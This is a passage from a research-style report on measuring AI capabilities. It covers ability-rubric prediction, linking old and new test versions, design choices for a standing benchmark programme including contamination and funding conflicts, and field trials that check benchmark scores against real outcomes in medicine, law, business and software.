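Factors and ability estimates also change with the population of models tested. When Epoch adds new models or benchmarks, old models' scores can shift slightly even if their results have not. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this by rating each question against a written standard. The OECD's scales are similar in form, and Kyllonen, who helped write its problem-solving scale, also worked on the Zhou study. But the OECD's experts rated AI systems, whereas Zhou and colleagues rated the questions and then tested the systems on them.

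Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that runs from level 0 to level 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and attention. Five cover broad areas of knowledge, such as the natural and social sciences. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, which make it harder without demanding a different ability.

GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample to check that the rubrics were clear. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled on joint ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with those averaged 0.86.

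The ratings show which abilities a benchmark requires, and these may not be the ones its name suggests. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but a model's success on it depended mainly on finding the relevant details in a long patient record. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for a valid benchmark: its questions should require a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and little of anything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

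They then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each level of each scale, they kept only the questions whose other demands were no higher than that level. This made a model less likely to fail a logic question because it lacked knowledge of chemistry. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities make up its profile, which does not depend on how the other 14 models did.

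One small reasoning model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark whose typical questions demand levels of only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, whose olympiad problems have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. It scored 61.8% on the easier version of OlymMATH and slightly less, 59.1%, on GPQA, which demands less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge. The model's ability profile explains all four results, even though they could be cited as evidence both that it can reason and that it cannot.

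For the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model. Given only a question's ratings, it estimated the chance that the model would answer correctly:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| from tasks used in training the program | 0.84 | 1 point |
| from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

AUROC is the probability that the program predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen question the model got right than for one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate models.

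A competing program, a fine-tuned Llama model that read the full text of each question, did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones, and it dropped much more than the ratings-based program on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over across tests. GPT-4o was the most predictable model under all three methods, including the two that did not use the ratings. This weakens the suspicion that it was predictable because the ratings it produced reflected its own weaknesses.

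This provides some of the evidence missing from the case for testing abilities, since a profile helped predict results on tests new to the program. However, the study covered only written questions, not images, robots or long agent tasks, and with an AUROC of 0.75, many individual predictions are wrong. The battery also has few good questions at level 5 or above, so it would need harder ones to measure the leading models of late 2026. Five areas of knowledge are too few for a programme meant to measure law and history separately, though researchers can add scales without discarding the existing ones.

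### Linking old tests to new ones

Most programmes will eventually replace their tests, and a trend that spans the change is only as reliable as the link between the versions. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data could not support the forecast, so he audited the data instead. His record covers 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight) and ends on 12 August 2026.

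Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the closed systems lacked a computing estimate, mostly because their developers disclose little, and none of the open-weight systems had a time horizon. A forecast of how time horizons grow with computing power would therefore be based on seven systems that Costa describes as historically clustered.

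The record also depends heavily on METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative events (73%), such as benchmark results and field experiments. If METR's tasks or methods have a bias, all 52 results may share it. As Costa acknowledges, this percentage describes his selection, not AI testing in general. Ho and colleagues found more than a thousand usable scores on other benchmarks.

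Costa's most useful result for a long-running programme is that changing the version of a test can change the measured rate of progress. METR had measured seven systems with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. Costa found a slope of 1.21 between the logarithms of the two sets of results, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The slope would be 1 if the new version only made every task harder by the same factor, and a doubling on the old scale would still be a doubling on the new one. With a slope of 1.21, a doubling on version 1.0 would be a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1, and a doubling time of six months would become about five months.

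He also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems that had taken both. The slope was 0.98 on the logit scale (which item response theory uses), but 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with their logarithms. An analyst could therefore conclude that the new test preserved the old scale or stretched it considerably, depending on the formula. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning than MMLU, so even a perfect statistical link would not prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

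Because so few systems were tested on both versions, Costa's comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a change of scale only if the change was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 such systems, assuming scores as noisy and as widely spread as those in his data. Testers could use fewer if they chose systems from across the whole range of ability.

Epoch's index has more data but still has this problem. Its original 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. If they were scattered at random, two benchmarks would have about seven models in common, as many as in Costa's METR comparison. Some pairs share more because Epoch runs many of the same models on its own benchmarks, and the method also uses indirect connections between benchmarks. New benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues think their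 method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet.

Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a test changes. Developers can withdraw or alter a closed model, but anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can run the same version again years later.

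## Designing a standing programme whose scores stay valid

Most of the tests described so far began as single releases, and their makers later had to repair or replace questions or change the scale. A standing programme would plan for these changes from the start. Three proposals for such a programme stand out, each addressing a different weakness in existing tests.

### Proposals for a lasting test

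In 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus announced that it was strongly considering an annual AGI benchmarking event, which would test the most general AI systems available and rank them by generality. Developers can build a system around any test they know in advance, so Metaculus planned to set new tasks each year without telling developers what they would be. It wanted to measure what François Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither a system nor its developers have met before. The results would also settle forecasting questions about AGI every year, so forecasters would soon find out how accurate their forecasts were.

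A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that a well-publicised contest would drive developers to chase higher scores and so speed up AI progress. Metaculus replied that it should not run one before carefully considering the consequences and consulting disinterested parties. It does not seem to have held the contest.

In July 2024 Metaculus started a series of contests in which AI programs predict real events. It planned 250 to 500 yes-or-no questions per contest, each open for 24 hours, and compared the programs with professional forecasters on some of them. By 2026 there were three seasons a year, each with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus (2026). The answers cannot leak, because nobody knows them when the questions open. But forecasting is only one skill, and questions in anatomy or contract law don't have this protection.

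The law professor Kevin Frazier proposed "Humanity's Best Exam" in a 2025 Regulatory Review article, *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*. He objects that the best-known tests focus on technical skill, misuse and the replacement of workers, which leaves the public with a gloomy picture of AI. His exam would set goals that benefit society, such as detecting a diabetic eye disease from retinal scans with over 95% accuracy, designing three new antibiotics within a year, or predicting local flash floods six hours ahead. An independent consortium of universities, non-profits, international organisations, subject specialists and civil society groups would run it, with money from philanthropy, governments and perhaps AI companies. Expert panels would update the tasks regularly. Frazier hopes developers will compete for high scores, the effect the Metaculus commenter feared.

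His tasks would work better as prizes than as measurements. Designing an antibiotic takes chemists and a laboratory as well as an AI model, so the model might not be the cause of a failure. The eye-disease target also needs a more careful definition, because if 5% of the people screened have the disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate.

Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" to check companies' claims of AGI, which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A judge designs several days of work for a test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional using a computer with internet access and ordinary software. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Neither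 knows the task beforehand, so developers cannot tune a system to it.

Ng imagines a competition but does not say who would run it, and nobody seems to have run one yet. His test comes closer to real employment than any of the benchmarks above, partly because it includes training and feedback. But even a system that passed in ten out of ten randomly chosen jobs might fail in about a quarter of all jobs. And if every judge invents a new task, nobody can tell whether next year's systems have improved or just been given easier tasks. A programme that tracks progress needs many secret tasks like Ng's and some way to keep their difficulty constant.

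### Fields and weights

The items in a test are a sample of all those its makers could have used, and they often choose that sample haphazardly. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, 42.6% reused at least some data from earlier benchmarks, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A programme would do better to list the kinds of problem in each field and then draw items from the whole list. A law section built from whatever bar-exam questions are online would mostly measure how well a model handles the topics that bar examiners choose to test.

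The number of items matters as much as their source. Suppose that a programme covers 60 disciplines with 100 items each, and that a system answers half of them correctly. The margin of error for a score *p* on *n* items, at 95% confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

| Score reported for | Items | Margin at 50% correct |
|---|---|---|
| one discipline | 100 | ±10 points |
| a group of six disciplines | 600 | ±4 points |
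| all 60 disciplines | 6,000 | ±1.3 points |

The programme could therefore rank systems overall long before it could show which fields they have mastered. If two systems' errors are unrelated, an overall gap of 2 points is enough to rank them with reasonable confidence, but the gap within a single discipline would need to be about 14 points.

A chart of the 60 separate scores would also show strengths and weaknesses that don't exist. If a system would get exactly half of all possible items right in every discipline, its best score would typically be about 62% and its worst about 38%. A newspaper might report that AI is good at geology and bad at linguistics, even though the difference was entirely due to chance.

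Mastery is even harder to establish. If mastery means answering more than 90% of all possible items correctly, a system would have to get 96 of the 100 sampled items right before testers could rule out luck at the usual statistical standard. A system whose true rate is 93% would score that high only about one time in six. Until a programme has several hundred items per discipline, it would be wiser to publish scores for groups of related fields.

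Weights have less effect on precision. If ten of the 60 disciplines counted for half of the total, the overall margin would rise only from 1.3 to 1.7 points. The programme can therefore choose weights to suit its purpose, for example by weighting disciplines equally or by the number of people who work in them. It should publish each discipline's results so that others can apply their own weights.

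Sections with different names may still measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models more alike than tests of different concepts. For most abilities, they did not. Reasoning and knowledge tests, for instance, were barely distinguishable. Assuming separate abilities for a reasoning test and a knowledge test improved predictions of individual answers by 0.011 AUROC, less than the 0.016 gained by assuming separate abilities for two reasoning tests.

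A test's format often mattered more than its subject. When Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they grouped formats only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. In one test of social bias, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may miss it through poor reasoning rather than prejudice. Models' rankings on this test were more like their rankings on reasoning tests than their rankings on other bias tests.

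These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in AI models because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, their method does not remove the general factor that makes strong models better at nearly everything. The lesson about format is better supported. If a programme tested law with essays marked by an AI judge and chemistry with multiple-choice questions, a model's apparent weakness in law could be a weakness in writing essays that the judge scores highly. Using the same mix of formats in every field would avoid this problem.

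### Writers and reviewers

FrontierMath shows how many errors can survive a careful process. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a researcher hours to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam had much the same effect.

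A programme should therefore review items before release and also set money aside to re-examine them after strong models have tried them. When several good models give the same "wrong" answer to a question, the answer key may be wrong. Human specialists need to make the final decision, or the key will gradually shift toward the models' answers.

GPQA, the science test that Artificial Analysis has since dropped, used another check worth copying. Experts from other fields tried its questions, which showed, for example, that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham credits this effort with keeping the test useful for about two years, even though reasoning models arrived during that time.

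### The people in the human baseline

A human baseline can vary several-fold with the way testers count. To get one for FrontierMath, Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about 40 people with exceptional mathematical ability. They worked in eight teams and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no AI. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the same problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives several versions of the result:

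| Way of counting | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| average team | 19% | 22% |
| problems that at least one team solved | about 35% | 22% |
| average team, adjusted to the full benchmark's mix of difficulty | about 30% | about 37% |
| at least one team, with the same adjustment | 52% | about 37% |

The model beats people in two rows and loses in the other two. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it gives people up to eight attempts and the model only one. The average team's score was lowered because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI settled on a baseline of 30% to 50% for the full benchmark, but noted a reason to doubt the adjustment, which predicted 37% for o4-mini when the model actually scored 19%. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same factor, the corrected scores would be about 15% and 27%.

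Twenty-three problems are also too few for a precise comparison. The model solved five, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 44%.

No formula can settle which group of people to compare AI with, but testers can report whom they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. Epoch's contest meets most of these requirements, while the news reports that give experts' score on Humanity's Last Exam as 90% include none of this information.

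Epoch's prizes and fees for its human baseline came to roughly $6,000, if each prize went to a whole team. At that rate, repeating the contest in 60 disciplines would cost about $360,000, for only 23 items each, and surgeons and tax lawyers would expect more than $150 for an afternoon. The programme would also have to pay for new tests whenever it replaced items, because a human score applies only to the items that people attempted.

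An existing exam can supply fresh questions, a human baseline and trained graders. In the podcast, Burnham praises how Google took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google submitted its model's solutions anonymously, and the judges marked them by the same process as the school students' work. A standing programme could make similar arrangements with medical boards and bar examiners, though many academic fields have no such exam for specialists.

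A programme for tracking progress toward AGI has to compare AI with people if AGI means the human range of abilities, as it does for Ng and for DeepMind. Some researchers reject that comparison altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises an article in *Science* that calls for an alternative to asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. That may be good advice for evaluating a medical tool.

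### Tools and budgets

A programme has to fix what a system may use during the test, or its scores will depend on how much the tester allows as well as on the system's ability. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model scored 32% on FrontierMath, while Epoch's run of the public version gave 11%. Elliot Glazer, who led the FrontierMath project, did not know what explained the higher figure, but suggested some combination of extreme computing, tools, a special harness and majority voting over many answers.

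Epoch AI now publishes its exact test conditions. According to its description of version 2, a model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and use up to 1 million tokens per problem. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message.

Budget limits also need regular review, since a budget that was generous in 2025 may cut off a later model partway through a long solution. If testers raise the limit, they should rerun some older models under the new one to avoid the uncertainty that affects the Remote Labor Index. They could also publish a second score for each system using its developer's preferred harness, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra.

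One run per item may not be enough either. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 of the hardest FrontierMath problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight across both. The two runs used different software, so chance may not explain all of the difference, but either run alone would have missed two of the eight problems the model could solve.

### Secret items and how to replace them

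The evidence on contamination is mixed, and the age of the test probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers from Xinxu AI and GAIR found that some base models (models with only their initial training on large amounts of text) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their instructions. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items across 20 benchmarks, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction is probably too harsh, since a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them before.

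*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) measures the effect of contamination on forecasting questions, where a model could have learned the outcome because the event happened before its training data ended. Models were up to 26 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions. The gap between models that run on companies' servers and those that researchers run on their own machines was 35.8% on all questions but only 8.9% on uncontaminated ones. Most of the apparent advantage in forecasting may therefore have come from knowing the outcomes. Google's Gemini models were also more confident on contaminated questions, but Anthropic's models gained about as much accuracy without becoming more confident, so testers can't rely on unusual confidence to detect a leak.

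*GIM* (2026), by contrast, found little evidence that making items public had inflated scores. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the benchmark's public and private items had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public ones. But the benchmark was new, so its public items had had little time to spread. The comparison might also miss a leak that helped every model equally. If the researchers estimated the items' difficulty from these same models' answers, such a leak would make the public items look easier instead of making the models look more able.

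*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that scores become less informative as a test ages and its exposure grows. Once a test is partly saturated and partly leaked, most of the information it still provides comes from a few hard items that models have not seen.

Keeping items private slows this decline but doesn't stop it. To test a closed model, testers usually have to send the questions to its developer's servers, where the company could record them. One reader of the Metaculus proposal suggested that companies promise not to. Testers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on their own computers. Developers can also make a test less valid without seeing its questions. Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field works to raise its scores on one benchmark, it ends up keeping the techniques that suit that benchmark. The same thing happens on a small scale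 each time a developer learns its score on a private test and keeps only the changes that raised it.

Replacing items is therefore unavoidable. If the programme with 6,000 items retired a third of them every year, it would need 2,000 new ones, and the remaining 4,000 could link one year's scale to the next. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for what became 2,500 public questions, or $200 each. At that price the new items would cost $400,000 a year, excluding the cost of review.

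The programme could then publish the retired items. This would help the public see what a higher score means, which Glazer noted they cannot do when the problems are secret. He wondered whether keeping FrontierMath private was worth the trouble, and suggested that future projects might instead collect a batch of new problems, test all the models on them at once and then release them.

AI models can write new items more cheaply. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that does this and checks for memorisation by hiding part of a question, such as one of the answer options, and asking a model to supply it. Three leading models guessed the hidden part far less often than they did on existing benchmarks, so they had probably not memorised the new questions, though the questions could still be poor. A model may also leave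 out the kinds of problem that it and competing models often get wrong, so specialists would still need to choose what to test.

### Who pays and who audits

FrontierMath is also the best-known case of a conflict of interest in AI testing. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems, and their secrecy was a large part of the benchmark's appeal. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, and Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about the connection to OpenAI. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argues that most contributors had the impression that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only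 Epoch would run the test.

Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except that it would not receive the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had not prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

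Epoch defended the funding by saying that a benchmark of this quality needs substantial resources and that working with industry gives it more influence. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the problems to develop o3. Nobody has shown otherwise, but Epoch's project lead said at the time that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set, which did not yet exist.

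A company can benefit from such access without training on the problems, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. A held-out set provides only a limited check on this. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the margin of error on the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 is about 13 points, so a 5-point advantage would probably go unnoticed. OpenAI would also still receive the questions for the 50 problems and could work out the answers. On the harder Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the answers for 20 of the 48 problems.

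In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Only OpenAI had special access, so a developer evidently doesn't need it to score highly. Special access may still have helped in December 2024, when OpenAI's lead was much harder for outsiders to explain.

The rules on access probably matter more than who provides the money. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate to cover participants' computing costs in the Metaculus forecasting contests, but they cannot get the answers in advance. A programme could accept money from AI companies if they paid into a common fund, had no right to see items or delay publication, and could not stop the organisers from naming them.

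Secrecy also makes an outside auditor more important. FutureHouse and Alibaba could find errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. Only people with access could do the same for FrontierMath, and Epoch took about 19 months to publish its corrections. The independent auditor that DeepMind's framework calls for would need the private items and their answers, enough money to hire specialists to check a random sample of items from each field, and the right to rerun some of the tests. It should also publish an annual estimate of the answer key's error rate.

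### Whether tests can keep up

Scores on FrontierMath rose from under 2% to nearly 90% in 19 months. If a test that took so much effort to build can become obsolete that quickly, a programme might spend its whole budget on items that are too easy by the time they are ready.

On the Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, agrees that benchmarking costs are rising as AI improves, but he expects the value of good measurements to rise too. He reasons that if every other test were saturated, the only team with an unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. Burnham is more optimistic and suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. He argues that as long as people can find useful tasks that AI fails at after half a day of trying, they can build a benchmark from them. He also thinks a test that turns out to be saturated on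 release is informative, because it shows that AI can already do something the test's makers thought was hard.

Lead time may be a more serious obstacle than money. Burnham recommends publishing a few hard items early and abandoning the project if models solve them. AI can also speed up the work, and Adamczewski guesses that it roughly doubles his own speed, though he warns that people are bad at estimating this. Both think it helps more with some steps than others. In FrontierMath's companion set of unsolved problems, the bottleneck is finding suitable problems, and Burnham doubts that AI is good at that.

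Another approach is to choose a type of task that testers can make harder almost without limit. In Adamczewski's benchmark MirrorCode, an AI must rebuild a computer program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. The programs range from tiny utilities to ones with about 100,000 lines, and could in principle go up to the largest ever written. Many of the early tasks became saturated during development. AI rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an unassisted engineer several weeks, but did not complete the hardest tasks within a billion tokens. Few disciplines have tasks that are this easy to scale, and testers can't, for example, make a history question ten times harder by making the archive ten times larger.

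To test for generality itself, Burnham suggests keeping two very different tests hidden, such as routine office work and new video games, and watching whether scores rise on both at the same time. One difficulty he sees is that a company may happen to buy training material that closely resembles a hidden test. Secrecy would not prevent this, because other people can have the same idea for a task.

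## Test scores checked against real use

Keeping test items secret, correcting the answer key and testing every model under the same conditions don't show whether a higher score means better work. To find that out, a programme has to measure *criterion validity*, the degree to which test scores predict a result that matters outside the test (the criterion).

### How psychologists validate an exam

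The usual criterion for a university admissions test is students' university grades. Researchers record applicants' scores, wait until the students finish their first year, and calculate the correlation between scores and grades. They also check whether the test improves on predictions from school grades alone, because otherwise the university could drop it.

Only admitted students get university grades, and their test scores are usually high and close together. Suppose the correlation between test scores and grades would be 0.6 among all applicants. If the admitted students' scores are only half as spread out, the correlation among them falls to about 0.35, although the test hasn't changed. Similarly, an AI benchmark could distinguish useful models from useless ones across several years of releases and still be a poor guide to which of this month's leading models to buy.

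AI researchers rarely collect data from outside the laboratory to check test scores against. Of the 71 quantitative events in Costa's record of AI progress, 62 are benchmark results and only four are field experiments.

### Tests that predict other tests

The easiest substitute for a real outcome is another test. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open-weight models on four well-known commonsense tests and on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what a character falsely believes. They then checked whether adding the commonsense scores to model size and scores on unrelated tests improved predictions of performance on the tasks. The commonsense scores helped consistently on three tasks. On three others, whether they helped depended on the measure used. Predictions remained poor for the last two, one of which was recognising types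 of sarcasm.

They also tried repaired versions of the four tests, with faulty questions removed or reworded. Most of these ranked the models much as the originals had, and they predicted performance on the other tasks no better.

Tests built from paid work, such as GDPval, may measure much the same abilities as academic tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had taken all of 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to represent professional work. Those four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor. Describing each model by three factors instead of one predicted its work-related scores slightly better. But the improvement was equal to only about 4% of the variation in scores, it disappeared with some statistical methods, and the academic benchmarks showed it too. Zhu did not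 compare any of the scores with economic results.

### Trials in medicine and law

The best evidence about a real outcome comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot tumours.

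Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. The other cancers appeared between screenings, in 1.55 women per thousand with AI and 1.76 without. That difference of about 11 women could be chance, but the results did show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Earlier analyses of the trial had found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

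Missed cancers are an excellent criterion, but they take years to measure. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the main result appeared in January 2026. Many AI benchmarks become saturated in less time, so a similar trial of a chatbot would probably report on a model that few people still used.

Trials in law have been quicker and smaller. The main court in Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, in which a debt collector wins because the defendant never responded. Its attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the documents (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). They had 66 law students review real cases, half of them with the assistant. The assistant raised accuracy by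 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so the trial doesn't show how much the assistant would help the court's attorneys.

In another trial, with about 100 law students, the benefit of AI depended on the stage of the work. AI improved their synthesis of legal sources by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. The students who had used it also did better on the next task, which everyone did without AI. But when all of them used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved while strong ones sometimes got worse.

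### Trials in business and software

Results in business vary just as much with the task. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises experiments in which an AI assistant raised productivity in a call centre, mostly among novices and less skilled workers. But management consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

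The contrast is most striking in software. In one experiment, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8% faster. The task was to write a basic web server, which is small, self-contained and probably similar to a lot of code the model had seen in training. METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), instead studied 16 developers working on their own projects, on which they had spent an average of five years.

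The developers listed 246 jobs that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But the jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

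Newer tools have probably reversed this result, but METR has had trouble measuring the size of the change. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time and the new ones in 4% less, but either difference could be due to chance.

The true time savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for money. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

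Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it but less reliable, as the first trial showed. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

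### AI alone and people with AI

Most of these trials measure a person who uses AI, while nearly all benchmarks measure AI alone. Three studies measured both on the same tasks:

| Task | People without AI | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking court cases (accuracy) | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Business analysis and writing (grade out of 7) | 3.5 | from about 3.3 to over 6, depending on the model | about 4.3 |
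| Identifying a medical condition from symptoms | better than people with AI | 95% | under 34.5% |

The first row is the Los Angeles trial. The students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, although the difference may be due to chance. They could check its highlighted passages quickly, and they caught most of its mistakes.

The business results come from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 language models or none. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the work. Access to AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and each year of model progress cut task time by about a further 8%.

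Quality followed a different pattern. On analytical tasks, the models' own work improved by half a grade for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but the work of people using those models didn't improve. With a weak model, people raised a draft graded about 3.5 to 4.3. With the strongest models, they started with a draft graded 5 or 6 and also ended at about 4.3. A benchmark that correctly ranked these models by the quality of their own work would not have predicted the quality of what their users handed in.

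This may not hold in every profession. In a 2024 experiment with 300 translators, also published as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali found that ten times the computing power made translators 12.3% faster and improved their grades. A translator can compare each sentence with the original, whereas a consultant may not be able to tell that the model's report is better than the edited version.

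The medical results are the most worrying. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine, and they were better at naming a relevant condition and about equally good at deciding whether to seek care.

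One problem was that people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

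Bean, Payne and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. The two were largely unrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests in which AI models played the patients didn't predict the human users' results either. The chatbots were from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms.

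This is one of the few studies that directly compare benchmark scores with results in use. It mostly shows that scores failed to predict which medical scenarios people would get wrong. Because it covers only three models, it shows little about whether scores predict which model would serve people best. Merali tested enough models to address that question but compared them by release date and computing power, not by benchmark scores. No published study seems to have correlated benchmark scores with results in real workplaces across many models. Such a study would need a lot of models, because with 13, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

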